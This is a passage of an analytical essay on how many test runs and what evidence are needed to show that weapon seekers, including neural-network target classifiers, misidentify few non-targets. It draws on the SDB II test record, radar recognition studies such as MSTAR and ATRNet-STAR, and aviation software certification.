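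A neural network's detection threshold has to be calibrated on data before it corresponds to a known false-alarm rate. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing Based on Machine Learning* (Braca, Millefiori and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this by running the trained network on another dataset, examining how its scores are distributed when no target is present, and choosing the threshold that gives the wanted false-alarm probability. A threshold of 0.8 might then be the score that one empty sample in 1,000 exceeds, for this network and this kind of data. Developers have to recalibrate the threshold if they retrain the network, and may have to if the seeker moves from desert to farmland. A requirement for a learned seeker therefore has to specify the calibration data, including where and in what conditions testers collected it, as well as the false-alarm rate.

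Some hand-written scores have no unit either. The engineer who scored the band along the side of a vehicle from 0 to 1 had to choose the threshold of 0.7 by trying it on examples, much as her colleague would for his network. But she can predict what will lower her score, which he cannot do for his network's score.

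## How many test runs a misidentification limit requires

In the example of one tank among 50 lorries, nine in ten declarations are correct only if the seeker misidentifies no more than 0.2 percent of lorries. Testers cannot observe that rate directly, so they fly the seeker past lorries, count its mistakes and calculate how high the true rate could still be. A lower limit in the contract requires more runs, and soon more real weapon releases than a programme can afford.

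### Runs without a mistake

Suppose a seeker misidentifies 5 percent of lorries, and the runs are independent, meaning that a mistake on one run doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next. The seeker then has a 95 percent chance of being right on one run and a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) of being right on ten in a row. Ten runs without a mistake are therefore weak evidence that its true error rate is below 5 percent. The chance of 59 runs without a mistake is only 4.8 percent, so that result would give testers good reason to think the true rate is below 5 percent.

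A seeker with misidentification rate p gets through n runs without a mistake with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper 95 percent limit after n clean runs, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Solving for n gives the number of clean runs needed to demonstrate a limit of p, n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Limit to demonstrate | Clean runs needed at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
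| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The 2 percent rate in the lorry example would take 149 clean runs, and the 0.2 percent rate 1,497. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a paper on certifying software, estimates the limit as about 3 divided by the number of clean runs. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion would therefore take about three billion clean runs. Aviation requires roughly that rate, per flight hour, for key aircraft components, according to *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), so it cannot rely on testing alone.

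As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, 95 percent confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. It doesn't mean that the seeker has a 95 percent chance of meeting the limit. Higher confidence requires more runs. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) works through a stop-sign recogniser that must fail on at most 0.2 percent of signs, with 99.99 percent confidence. That takes 4,601 trials without a failure, compared with 1,497 for 95 percent confidence.

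In that example only images with a stop sign count, because the failure is missing one. Misidentification means taking a non-target for a target, so only runs past non-targets count, and a thousand flawless runs past tanks would not show how the seeker responds to lorries.

The limit also covers only the conditions the testers sampled, and the stop-sign paper adds a separate term for use outside them. If a seeker errs on 1 percent of lorries in tested conditions and 20 percent in untested ones, and one lorry in 20 appears in untested conditions, the overall error rate is 1.95 percent. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) deals with a related gap by setting a stricter limit for the test than for use. In its example, a learned detector may miss at most 12.4 percent of cases in use, so it may miss at most 10 percent in the test.

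Testers also have to fix the seeker's threshold before the test. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, used the formula above to size tests of software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-checkout tills. They set the threshold after the test, just high enough to catch every under-age person tested, and note that this can make the software look more reliable than it is.

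### Allowing for mistakes, and stopping early

Requiring a perfect score fails many good seekers. A seeker with a true misidentification rate of 0.5 percent, half of a 1 percent limit, gets through 299 runs without a mistake only 22 percent of the time. Even a seeker with a 0.1 percent rate would fail about one test in four. Testers can instead allow a few mistakes in a longer test.

| Mistakes allowed | Runs for a 5% limit | Runs for a 1% limit | Runs for a 0.1% limit |
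|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 7,752 |

With three mistakes allowed in 773 runs, the seeker with the 0.5 percent rate passes about 46 percent of the time. The testers must choose the row of the table in advance. If they plan 299 runs but would continue to 473 after one mistake because the table allows it, a seeker whose true rate is exactly 1 percent can pass at either point, and its chance of passing rises from 5 percent to 7.6 percent.

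In sequential testing, the testers can check the results after every run because they set the stopping rules in advance. In the version the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, they choose an acceptable misidentification rate, say 0.1 percent, and an unacceptable one, say 1 percent. After each run they calculate how much more likely the results are under one rate than under the other. Each clean run shifts this ratio slightly towards the lower rate, and each mistake shifts it towards the higher rate by a factor of ten. If the testers accept a 5 percent risk of each kind of wrong decision, the seeker passes after 326 clean runs, or after 581 runs with one mistake. It fails if it makes a second mistake within the first 185 runs.

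The good seeker needs slightly more runs than in the fixed test, but a bad one fails quickly. One that misidentifies 5 percent of lorries makes its second mistake after about 40 runs on average. *System comparison procedures for automatic target recognition systems* applies Wald's test to choosing between two recognition systems, because collecting and processing the images is slow and expensive. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses a newer type of limit that remains valid however often the testers check the results and needs only modestly more runs than a fixed test.

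### What the SDB II releases show

The SDB II programme made only a small fraction of the real releases needed to demonstrate such limits. DOT&E does not state in its reviews whether the bomb's classifier is hand-written or learned, but the calculation is the same for both.

The bomb succeeded in 19 of 22 guided flights, which puts the lower 95 percent confidence limit on its success rate at 68 percent. A bomb with that true rate would do at least as well about one time in 20. If all three failures had causes other than recognition, the seeker would have labelled its target correctly 19 times out of 19, but its true error rate could still be as high as 15 percent, or about one vehicle in seven.

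The formula in many textbooks subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the score, which gives a lower limit of 74 percent instead of 68. NIST, the American standards agency, presents this formula as a method for large samples. After a test without mistakes, it gives an upper limit of zero on the error rate, as if the seeker could never err. *Confidence intervals for ATR performance metrics* (2001) warned that the common methods have limited accuracy in tests of automatic target recognition, where samples are small and scores are close to 0 or 100 percent. In *Accurate confidence intervals for binomial proportion and Poisson rate estimation* (2003), the US Air Force researcher Ross published programs that calculate better limits.

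DOT&E reported the same score of 19 out of 22 in its annual reviews for fiscal years 2017 and 2018, although the Air Force had dropped 18 bombs in the government-managed series by the first review and all 31 by the second. The 22 flights therefore cannot be all of the bomb's guided releases, and the reviews do not explain which ones they include.

By the end of the first phase of operational testing in May 2019, the Air Force had released 59 bombs from the F-15E. According to DOT&E, 43 of them used the normal attack mode, in which the radar and infrared sensors find the target. The other 16 provided little or no evidence about recognition, because eight flew to fixed coordinates and eight followed a laser spot. Even if all 43 had succeeded, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 6.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

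DOT&E counted 45 successes, nine failures and five "no tests" among the 59 releases. Three of the failures came from separate problems with the seeker or its algorithms, but DOT&E doesn't say whether the seeker misclassified anything in those three. If they all happened among the 43 normal attacks, and the other 40 were fair and successful trials of the seeker, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 17 percent. The programme has since changed the software to fix the faults it understood, which raises the question of how many of the old results still count.

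With so few releases, scoring decisions also affect the result. The board that scored the tests had counted 11 failures. DOT&E treated two of them as no tests because a ground controller's system that was not in service had sent the bombs faulty guidance, which raised the success rate from 80 percent (45 of 56) to 83 percent (45 of 54). Partway through the same tests, bombs had flown reliably in 17 of 20 attempts, exactly the 85 percent that the Air Force ultimately required. DOT&E warned that this was "insufficient to state with confidence" that the weapon would meet its requirement, and the lower limit on 17 out of 20 is about 66 percent. DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II* mentions a classified report of July 2020 that contains fuller results.

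### What it would cost to drop more

HigherGov's *Small Diameter Bomb II* reports that the Air Force requested $307.7 million for 806 of the bombs in fiscal year 2026, or about $382,000 each, including containers, training equipment and other support. At that price, the bombs alone would cost about $114 million for 299 releases and $1.1 billion for 2,995. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Budget Plan Seeks to Boost Munitions* reports that the Air Force requested only 373 bombs for fiscal year 2027. At that rate, the larger test would use eight years of purchases.

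Other programmes can demonstrate a somewhat lower failure rate. GAO reported in 2026 that the US Army plans to use 240 missiles in testing a replacement for the Stinger, a small anti-aircraft missile. If every missile provided a fair trial of the seeker and all the trials succeeded, they would show a failure rate below 1.2 percent.

Besides costing money, test runs can be hard to complete. In fiscal year 2024 the Navy tried seven times to complete its last two SDB II test events on the F/A-18E/F and failed every time. DOT&E attributed the failures to weather, a bomb that would not leave its rack, wrong cryptographic keys, a weapon malfunction and incompatible radio networks. On land, range safety rules kept the Navy from releasing the bomb at the full required distance. NAVAIR's *Navy declares initial operational capability for SDB II on Super Hornet* (2026) reports that the Navy has since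 declared the bomb operational on that aircraft.

### Captive runs are cheaper but related

SDB II's roughly 2,260 captive-carry runs took about 483 hours of seeker operation, or one run every 13 minutes on average. If all of those runs had been independent and free of recognition mistakes, they would put an upper limit of 0.13 percent on the error rate. DOT&E reports that the seeker operated for all those hours "without a single failure", but that appears to mean the equipment kept working. DOT&E does not publish a recognition score for the captive runs or say how many of them were flown past non-targets.

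The runs were probably not independent either. The testers flew them in rounds, and runs in the same round are likely to share a place, a season and a set of vehicles. If the seeker misidentifies a lorry with a tall canvas cover on the first pass, it will probably do so again on the second. The within-round correlation measures this dependence. It is 0 if results in the same round are no more alike than results in different rounds, and 1 if every run in a round has the same result.

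The effective sample is the number of independent runs that would estimate the error rate equally well. For rounds of m runs with within-round correlation r, it equals the total number of runs divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r. Nobody has published the correlation for SDB II, so the table below is hypothetical. It assumes 20 rounds of 113 runs each with no recognition mistakes and, as a rule of thumb, puts the effective sample into the formula for clean runs.

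| Assumed within-round correlation | Effective sample | Upper 95 percent limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,260 | 0.13% |
| 0.01 | 1,066 | 0.28% |
| 0.1 | 185 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 7.3% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% |

A correlation of 0.1 makes the limit 12 times higher. Flying more runs in the same rounds would hardly help, because 20 rounds at that correlation can provide no more information than 200 independent runs. To bring the limit back to 0.13 percent, the testers would need about 244 rounds of the same size, preferably in different places with different vehicles.

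The number of rounds is uncertain, because DOT&E's review for fiscal year 2018 gives 20 and its review for 2017 gives 17, with the same number of runs and hours. With 17 equal rounds and a correlation of 0.1, the limit would be 1.9 percent. The rounds were uneven in size, which reduces the effective sample a little further. DOT&E reported that by 2015 the programme had flown 1,833 runs in only 12 rounds.

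If errors are correlated, even a long clean record can be misleading. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies this problem for nuclear plant software and self-driving cars. A good seeker that errs at random on 0.1 percent of runs has about a 10 percent chance of 2,260 clean runs. A worse seeker with a 1 percent error rate has a 99 percent chance if its mistakes always come together, so that it either fails the entire test or passes all of it. An assessor who seriously considered that the seeker might be the worse kind would therefore become less confident as the clean record grew. Salako and Zhao found that a few isolated failures can sometimes give more confidence than none, because they suggest that failures do not cluster. They conclude that testing is futile unless the assessor already has enough confidence in the system.

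### Simulation as a substitute for releases

Raytheon and the programme office also used the captive runs, together with the releases, to refine a computer model of the whole flight, the Integrated Flight Simulation. Engineers predict the flight with the model before each release and compare the prediction with what happened afterwards. Raytheon finished its report on the model's validity in July 2017. The Air Force's operational test agency then gave the model initial accreditation, which officially allows testers to use it for a stated purpose. The simulation, combined with warhead and reliability data, gives the single-shot kill probabilities in the requirement, including for cases in which nobody has dropped a bomb.

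DOT&E found the simulation adequate for "the kinematics flown in flight test to date", meaning the bomb's motion in conditions already flown. That finding does not cover whether the simulated seeker confuses the same vehicles as the real one. The simulation also had signature data only for older small boats, so DOT&E asked the Air Force to add data for modern ones.

DOT&E's 2016 guidance, in force when Raytheon finished its report, asked test planners to state which measure they would use to compare live and simulated results, and over what range of conditions. DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), which replaced it, also forbids testers from validating a model with the data they used to build, fit or train it. Under that rule, the SDB II team would have to set aside some captive runs for validation and refine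 the simulation only with the others. Ideally it would set aside every run from certain rounds, because two runs from the same round may be almost identical.

The manual also distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as testers add runs, from systematic uncertainty, which does not. A million simulated runs past lorries make the statistical uncertainty tiny, but if the simulated lorries are slightly too clean or too cold, every run contains the same error.

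This problem is worse for a learned classifier. For a rule that measures the temperature difference and size of a patch, engineers need to show that the simulation gets the temperature and size right. A neural network may respond to anything in the image, including fine texture or sensor noise that the simulation's designers thought unimportant, so engineers do not know which features of the simulation to check. A network trained partly on simulated images could also score well in simulation by recognising the simulator's quirks. The manual allows testers to extrapolate from live data using physical laws if they quantify the uncertainty. That works well for the flight path, but not for a network's answers, which follow no such law.

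Testers can at least measure how wrong the simulation is. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this for robots by running a few trials both for real and in simulation, then using the differences to correct the results of many more simulated trials. Suppose a seeker misidentifies 3 percent of lorries in 100,000 simulated runs. In 200 paired runs, it misidentifies 5 percent in reality and 3 percent in simulation. Adding the 2-point difference to the 3 percent from the 100,000 runs gives a corrected estimate of 5 percent, and most of its margin of error comes from the 200 pairs.

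The number of real runs that simulation saves depends on how closely the simulated results follow the real ones. *Sim2Val* (2025) shows that unlimited simulated runs reduce the variance of the estimate to 1 − ρ² times its value from real runs alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. To match the precision of 300 real runs alone, testers need about 57 real runs paired with simulated ones if ρ is 0.9, and 225 if ρ is 0.5.

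The method is least useful for rare mistakes, which matter most here. If a seeker almost never misidentifies a lorry, a few hundred paired runs may include no real mistakes, and testers then cannot estimate whether simulated mistakes coincide with real ones. They could compare the classifier's scores instead, but a simulation may reproduce ordinary scores well without reproducing the rare high ones that make the weapon attack a lorry.

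### Counting evidence from before the test

The formulas so far don't account for what the assessor knew before testing. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a statement of how likely each possible error rate seemed beforehand, and updates it with the test results. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, demonstrating a 1 percent limit takes 298 clean runs instead of 299.

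Few assessors can justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method that Salako and Zhao extend, needs much less. Suppose an assessor is 80 percent confident, before testing, that the misidentification rate is no higher than 0.1 percent. The method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits this statement, which is an 80 percent chance that the rate is exactly 0.1 percent and a 20 percent chance that it is just above the limit of 1 percent. The odds in the seeker's favour start at 4 to 1, and each run without a misidentification raises them by about 0.9 percent. They reach 19 to 1, which is 95 percent confidence, after 173 runs. An assessor who starts at 90 percent confidence needs only 83 runs, while one who starts at 50 percent needs 326, more than the ordinary formula requires.

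The saving therefore depends on whether the assessor can justify the 80 percent. For a rule-based seeker, she can point to logic she has read, bench tests of each condition and the physics of the signature. For a learned seeker, the obvious evidence is a good score on held-back images, but Shaya's results show that such a score can be a poor guide to performance on new scenes. Experience with similar systems is another possible source of evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme in which developers of self-driving cars start with limited use and expand it as safe driving accumulates. Cars can add to that record every day, but an armed force drops few guided bombs in peacetime.

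Readable logic can also reduce the number of runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* describes how to prove a program correct for most inputs and then test only the rest. Under the made-up rule for the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, the projectile never fires at anything less than a metre high. Suppose such conditions rule out 90 percent of the non-targets it will meet, and the contract limits misidentification to 0.1 percent of all non-targets. The projectile may then misidentify up to 1 percent of the remaining tenth, which takes 299 clean runs to demonstrate instead of 2,995. The proof does not cover a faulty height reading, so engineers still have to test the sensor. They would have no such proof for a network whose logic they cannot read, so they would need all 2,995 runs.

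## Why tested conditions say less about a neural classifier

Even a long series of test runs without a failure covers only the conditions tried. Testers fill the gaps by interpolation, inferring that a seeker that works at two kilometres and at four will also work at three.

### Why testers trust the points in between

For traditional machines, this inference rests on continuity. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argued that a system described by continuous functions "can contain no hidden surprises", because small changes in its inputs always cause small changes in its outputs. He contrasted such systems with software, which he argued offers no such guarantee.

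If engineers know how fast a score can change, they can calculate how low it could fall between tested conditions. Suppose the hand-written rule for tracked vehicles gives a score of 0.90 at two kilometres and 0.80 at four, and needs 0.7 to report a track. From the way the band along the vehicle's side shrinks and fades with distance, the engineer works out that the score cannot change by more than 0.1 per kilometre. In the worst case, the score falls from 0.90 at that rate, then climbs at the same rate to 0.80. Its lowest point is (0.90 + 0.80 − 0.1 × 2) / 2 = 0.75, so engineers can conclude without more test flights that the rule passes at every distance in between.

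If the score could change by 0.3 per kilometre, it could fall as low as 0.55, and the testers would need more test points. In general, if two neighbouring points clear the threshold by a margin m and the score changes by at most L per kilometre, the points can be up to 2m/L kilometres apart. With a margin of 0.15, the maximum spacing is three kilometres for L = 0.1, one kilometre for L = 0.3 and 100 metres for L = 3.

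Engineers rarely have a usable L for a network. Most networks are continuous functions too, but they compute a score from thousands of pixels, and no equation connects that score to distance. An L calculated from the network's parameters is usually far too loose a limit to help.

The calculation also holds everything except distance fixed. Testers list distance, angle and weather because the physics of the sensor makes them matter. A network may also respond to a factor that isn't on the list, so testers can fill in the whole table without ever varying that factor.

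A frozen network always gives the same output for the same image, so randomness is not the problem. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) notes that noise and faulty data affect every sensing system. According to the report, many AI models differ from other systems because theory explains little about how they respond to such data, and because they often fail in "non-intuitive and brittle" ways.

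### Recognising the field

The MSTAR radar images show how a network can come to depend on something outside the list of tested conditions. Shaya's network identified the right vehicle 73 percent of the time after training and testing on images with the vehicle blanked out. The blank square was the same size in every image, so it did not reveal the vehicle's size, and it left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A smaller square that left much more ground gave almost the same accuracy, 75 percent, so the clues were spread through the ground and not confined to the area next to the vehicle.

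Grass can give a network clues to a vehicle's type because its height, density and moisture affect how it reflects radar. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness in MSTAR differed between vehicle types, and followed nearly the same pattern in the training and test images. A network could therefore use that ratio to tell the types apart and score well on the standard test.

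Li and colleagues also measured how much eight networks relied on the ground. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and ground, and replaced these regions with noise in every combination. A region's contribution is the amount by which restoring it raises the score for the correct type, averaged over every order in which the regions could be restored. The ground supplied 27 to 50 percent of the total, though all eight networks classified 93 to 98 percent of the test images correctly. The most accurate network also relied on the ground the most. When they randomised the brightness ratio, the ground's share fell, but the larger networks still used its texture.

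The vehicle was still recognisable, since a network that saw only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings scored 98.5 percent in Shaya's tests. The images contained enough information in the vehicle and a good deal in the ground, so testers cannot tell from an accuracy figure which of them a network used. Shaya cites a more direct check by Belloni and colleagues, who trained a network on whole images and then removed the ground from the test images. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent, almost as far as when they removed the vehicle instead (27 percent). Part of that fall may come from the blanked areas, which the network had never seen in training.

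The ground in an image harms recognition when the terrain is new. Shaya trained networks on images from two open scenes in the newer ATRNet-STAR dataset and tested them in a city, a factory and woodland.

| What the network saw | Accuracy on held-back images from the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Only the ground | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings | 94.7% | 30.8% |

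Removing the background lowered the network's score by two points in the old scenes and raised it by eight in the new ones. Most of the drop between old and new scenes remained, so the background explains only part of it. Trees and buildings also hide vehicles, cast radar shadows on them and add reflections of their own.

The test scores in familiar scenes did not show which networks would do best in unfamiliar ones. Among the ten in *ATRNet-STAR*, the most accurate network under matched conditions (96.4 percent) came ninth in woodland, with 2.7 percent. The woodland images contain only 11 vehicle types, so guessing among those would give 9 percent, and seven of the ten networks scored lower than that. The best network in woodland, at 27.6 percent, had come fifth under matched conditions. Its developers had also trained it to separate the vehicle from its surroundings.

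### An angle between two tested angles

A change of scene is one kind of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. It is useful for testers to know how quickly accuracy falls as conditions move away from the tested ones, and Shaya's experiments with the radar's downward angle come close to measuring this for interpolation.

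Shaya trained networks on 230 images of each of 40 vehicle types, split across two or three angles, and then tested the networks at an angle in between.

| Training angles | Accuracy at the training angles | Angle in between | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and 60° | 76.5% | 45° | 71.3% |
| 15° and 45° | 81.1% | 30° | 72.5% |
| 15°, 30° and 60° | 71.0% | 45° | 66.6% |
| 15°, 45° and 60° | 72.8% | 30° | 68.1% |
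| 15° and 60° | 72.6% | 30° | 57.9% |
| 15° and 60° | 72.6% | 45° | 56.9% |

Accuracy fell at angles between the training angles, but it did not collapse. With a training angle 15 degrees away on each side, the networks lost between four and nine percentage points. Part of that loss may not be real, because the held-back images at the training angles probably resemble the training images closely, which would inflate accuracy there. Where the nearest training angles were 45 degrees apart, the networks lost about 15 points. Testers who checked only 15 and 60 degrees would have expected about 73 percent accuracy between them, but the actual figure was 57 percent.

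Having a training angle on both sides of the test angle hardly helped. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0 percent at 45 degrees, and one trained at both 30 and 60 scored 71.3 percent. The distance to the nearest training angle mattered most, but accuracy at a distance of 15 degrees still ranged from 37 to 73 percent. Networks trained at other angles were least accurate at the steepest angle. Shaya suggests that shadows and the strongest reflections change fastest there, but did not test this.

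### Unknown vehicles and small changes

Most classifiers choose from a fixed list. The last step usually converts the network's raw scores into shares that add up to 100 percent, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If an ambulance gets raw scores of 4 for lorry, 1 for tank and 0 for armoured carrier, the network reports "lorry" with a share of 94 percent. This means that the network rated the ambulance as more like a lorry than like a tank or armoured carrier, but the ambulance may still look little like any lorry in the training data.

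Extra training data can make this worse. When 30 vehicle types had training images at the test angle and ten did not, Shaya's networks tended to mistake the ten for the 30. At a gap of 30 degrees, they recognised the ten types 41 percent of the time if the other 30 also had no images at the test angle, but 29 percent of the time if the 30 had them. The networks had apparently learned to associate that angle with the 30 types. At a gap of 15 degrees, the loss was about two points. Shaya calls the wrong answers confident, but the experiment did not record the networks' scores.

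Developers can add a check that rejects unfamiliar objects. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared six large pretrained image models on this task without further training. Meta's DINOv2 did much better than the others, though still imperfectly. The unfamiliar images were plants, animals, landscapes and textures, which differ from the familiar ones far more than an unknown type of lorry differs from a known one.

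Networks can also change their answer after very small changes to an image. Researchers have found such changes by searching deliberately, and Li and colleagues cite studies in which small shifts in a vehicle's radar signature had this effect. In the formula above, L can therefore be very large in some directions. Ordinary sensor noise seldom points in those directions, so flight tests are unlikely to reveal them, but an enemy has a reason to look for them. Developers can reduce the sensitivity by training on deliberately difficult images, but that does not give testers a reliable value for L.

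### Training on simulated vehicles

A network trained only on simulated images faces a large distribution shift when it has to recognise real ones. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, with funding from the French defence ministry. They took ordinary 3D models of the ten MSTAR vehicles from the internet and simulated radar images of them from all sides. Networks trained on images from one simulator recognised 80.6 percent of the real MSTAR vehicles, and networks trained on images from another recognised 86.4 percent. The 3D models, materials and training method were the same, so the gap of almost six points came from the two simulators' approximations of radar physics. Training on images from both gave 87.9 percent.

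Many of the errors were understandable, such as labelling 20 percent of T-72 tanks as T-62s, which are similar in size and shape. Counting the two as one class raised accuracy to 92 percent. The paper also reports, without figures, a similar result for a different radar and different targets, using test data that the people who trained the networks had never seen.

The result is lower than the 99 percent that networks reach after training on real MSTAR images, but it is probably better evidence that the network recognizes the vehicles themselves. The training program chose the background of each simulated image at random, so the network could not learn to identify a vehicle from the ground around it.

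Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, studied the roughness of the ground under the vehicle, which changes the vehicle's signature because radar waves bounce between the two. Networks trained on simulated images scored 78 percent on real images when the simulation left out these reflections, 79 percent when it used perfectly flat ground, and between 82 and 86 percent with nine kinds of rough ground. Training on all nine at once gave an average of 86.5 percent, as good as the best single ground. In a further test on simulated images, networks trained on a single kind of ground lost almost four points on average when the ground changed, while those trained on all nine did well on each.

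So once engineers know that a condition matters, they can often train the classifier not to depend on it. They used radar physics to find this dependence, but it would have been less help in finding a quirk of grass texture in one field. Results from simulation can also be fragile. The 2026 paper reports that other researchers had reached almost 95 percent with simulated images carefully matched to the real vehicles, but that their methods fell to 66 percent in a slightly less favourable test.

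### Larger models

Shaya found that these weaknesses remained in SARATR-X, a network first trained on a much larger and more varied set of about 180,000 radar images. It matched the ordinary network's 99.1 percent on MSTAR, but with the vehicle blanked out it scored 79 percent, compared with the ordinary network's 73. On new ATRNet-STAR scenes it scored 16.8 percent, six points below the ordinary network. The official ATRNet-STAR results have the two designs in the opposite order, with 19.5 percent for SARATR-X and 16.5 for the ordinary network. Both teams used the same images, so details of the training procedure were enough to reverse the ranking outside the training conditions.

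In *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models*, Hirsch, Hopgood and colleagues (2026) applied DINOv3, a Meta model trained on 1.7 billion ordinary images, to blurry radar images of ten kinds of civilian vehicle in Dayton, Ohio. With only a new final layer, it scored 26.9 percent, where guessing would give 10. The best adaptation, which used photographs of the same kinds of vehicle to guide the training, reached 33.3 percent. When the researchers merged saloon cars, SUVs, pickups and vans into one class, the scores rose to 41 and 52 percent respectively. But those four types made up 40 percent of the test images, so a program that always answered "light vehicle" would have scored 40. The training data was also very uneven, with 364,291 images of saloon cars and 353 of articulated lorries.

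Large models lose accuracy on ordinary images too. *PoseBench* (2026) measured how well ten families of pretrained models match an object to stored views in a similar pose. Their scores were 21 to 40 percent lower for real images than for the stored views, and DINOv3's fell by 24 percent. The loss was 11 percent for the most symmetric objects and 31 percent for fully asymmetric ones.

Models that combine images and language can still follow misleading cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had got wrong because of such cues and added artificial variants. The best of 15 models available in mid-2025 answered 37 percent correctly. The questions were chosen to be difficult, so this figure does not represent the models' usual accuracy. However, extra training on examples of some misleading cues raised accuracy to 78 percent on kinds of cue not included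 in that training.

### Is testing the outputs enough?

Some engineers would answer that none of this matters if the weapon passes its tests, because hand-written software is not continuous either. Parnas stressed that software has too many possible states to test them all and that the mathematics of traditional engineering does not apply to it, yet armed forces buy weapons that contain a lot of software.

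*Proving Programs Continuous*, a commentary on research by Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, offers an explanation for why this works. A program can behave completely differently for each new input, but "programmers naturally strive toward continuity", because people prefer programs they can understand. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman proved that in some programs, such as those that sort or find the shortest route, a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Ordinary network training has no equivalent of this preference. It rewards correct answers on the training examples, so a rule about grass serves as well as a rule about tracks if both give correct answers on those examples.

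The better argument for black-box testing relies on random sampling rather than on continuity and interpolation between tested conditions. If testers pick the lorries at random from all those the weapon will ever meet, the formula for clean runs holds whatever is inside the seeker, so it applies equally to a neural network and a rule-based seeker.

This argument is correct, but its main condition is random sampling, and a weapon programme cannot sample at random from the lorries, fields and weather of a future war. Testers can sample fairly only from a test range. Parnas made a similar objection to missile defence, where the software would have to separate warheads from decoys whose characteristics nobody could know before the battle. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis et al., 2024), co-written by a DOT&E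 official, concludes that tests built around predefined rules are insufficient for AI, and that testers need a large dataset covering the operating conditions. Live tests alone seldom provide that much data.

### Rules fail outside the list too

Written logic does not protect against wrong assumptions. Parnas noted that fire-control software always contains assumptions about the characteristics of enemy weapons and targets, which affect even how it filters noise, and warned of "subtle but fatal errors" if the enemy changes those characteristics. Some of the Army's Wide Area Munitions hit tanks in places their engineers had not expected. Shaya cites work from 2004 and 2005 in which Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods older than deep networks also scored well by exploiting the ground in MSTAR images.

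A network may also work better than a rule-based seeker in difficult surroundings. Some of the learned detectors for sea clutter matched or beat the classical calculation. For vehicles, the ATRNet-STAR comparison contains only networks, so it doesn't show whether a hand-written rule would do better or worse than the 27.6 percent result in woodland. An armed force that rejected a network because nobody could explain it might end up with a rule that is easier to explain but fails more often.

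Some of the networks' failures were also foreseeable. In one ATRNet-STAR test, networks trained on a 60-degree sector of views and then had to recognise the same vehicles from the remaining sides. All ten did best on the sector from 300 to 360 degrees. An engineer would expect this if zero degrees is the front of the vehicle, because the left side is roughly a mirror image of the right.

The remaining difference is how well engineers can predict failures. For the made-up heat rule, they could calculate how warm the ground must be before the projectile stops firing. For a classical radar detector, they could calculate how many more false alarms to expect at the edge of a wood. For a network, they can predict that accuracy will fall as the angle moves away from the training data, but not by how much. At a given angular distance from that data, accuracy may be 37 percent or 73 percent.

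Testers could measure this difference by having the developers of a rule-based seeker and of a learned one write down, before a series of captive flights, which conditions they expect to cause misidentifications, much as the SDB II engineers predicted each release. If both teams were right about equally often, testers would have little reason to demand more evidence for the network in conditions they could not fly. If the network's developers predicted no better than chance, testers could infer very little about one condition from a pass in another.

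## Learning assurance in aviation certification

A neural network that passes in the tested conditions may still fail in others, a problem civil aviation regulators share with weapons testers. Regulators address this with learning assurance, which means collecting evidence about how developers chose the data and trained the network, as well as testing the result. Learning assurance extends a method that regulators have long used for hand-written software.

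### How aviation approves ordinary software

The standard for software on aircraft is DO-178C, or ED-12C in Europe. An international committee wrote it, and American and European regulators accept it. Safety analysts first work out the worst effect a software failure could have. That effect determines the software's level, which determines how strictly the developer has to work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
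|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually many deaths and the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every branch |
| C | Major: a much higher workload for the crew, or possible injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: some inconvenience or extra work | 26 | No set amount of code |

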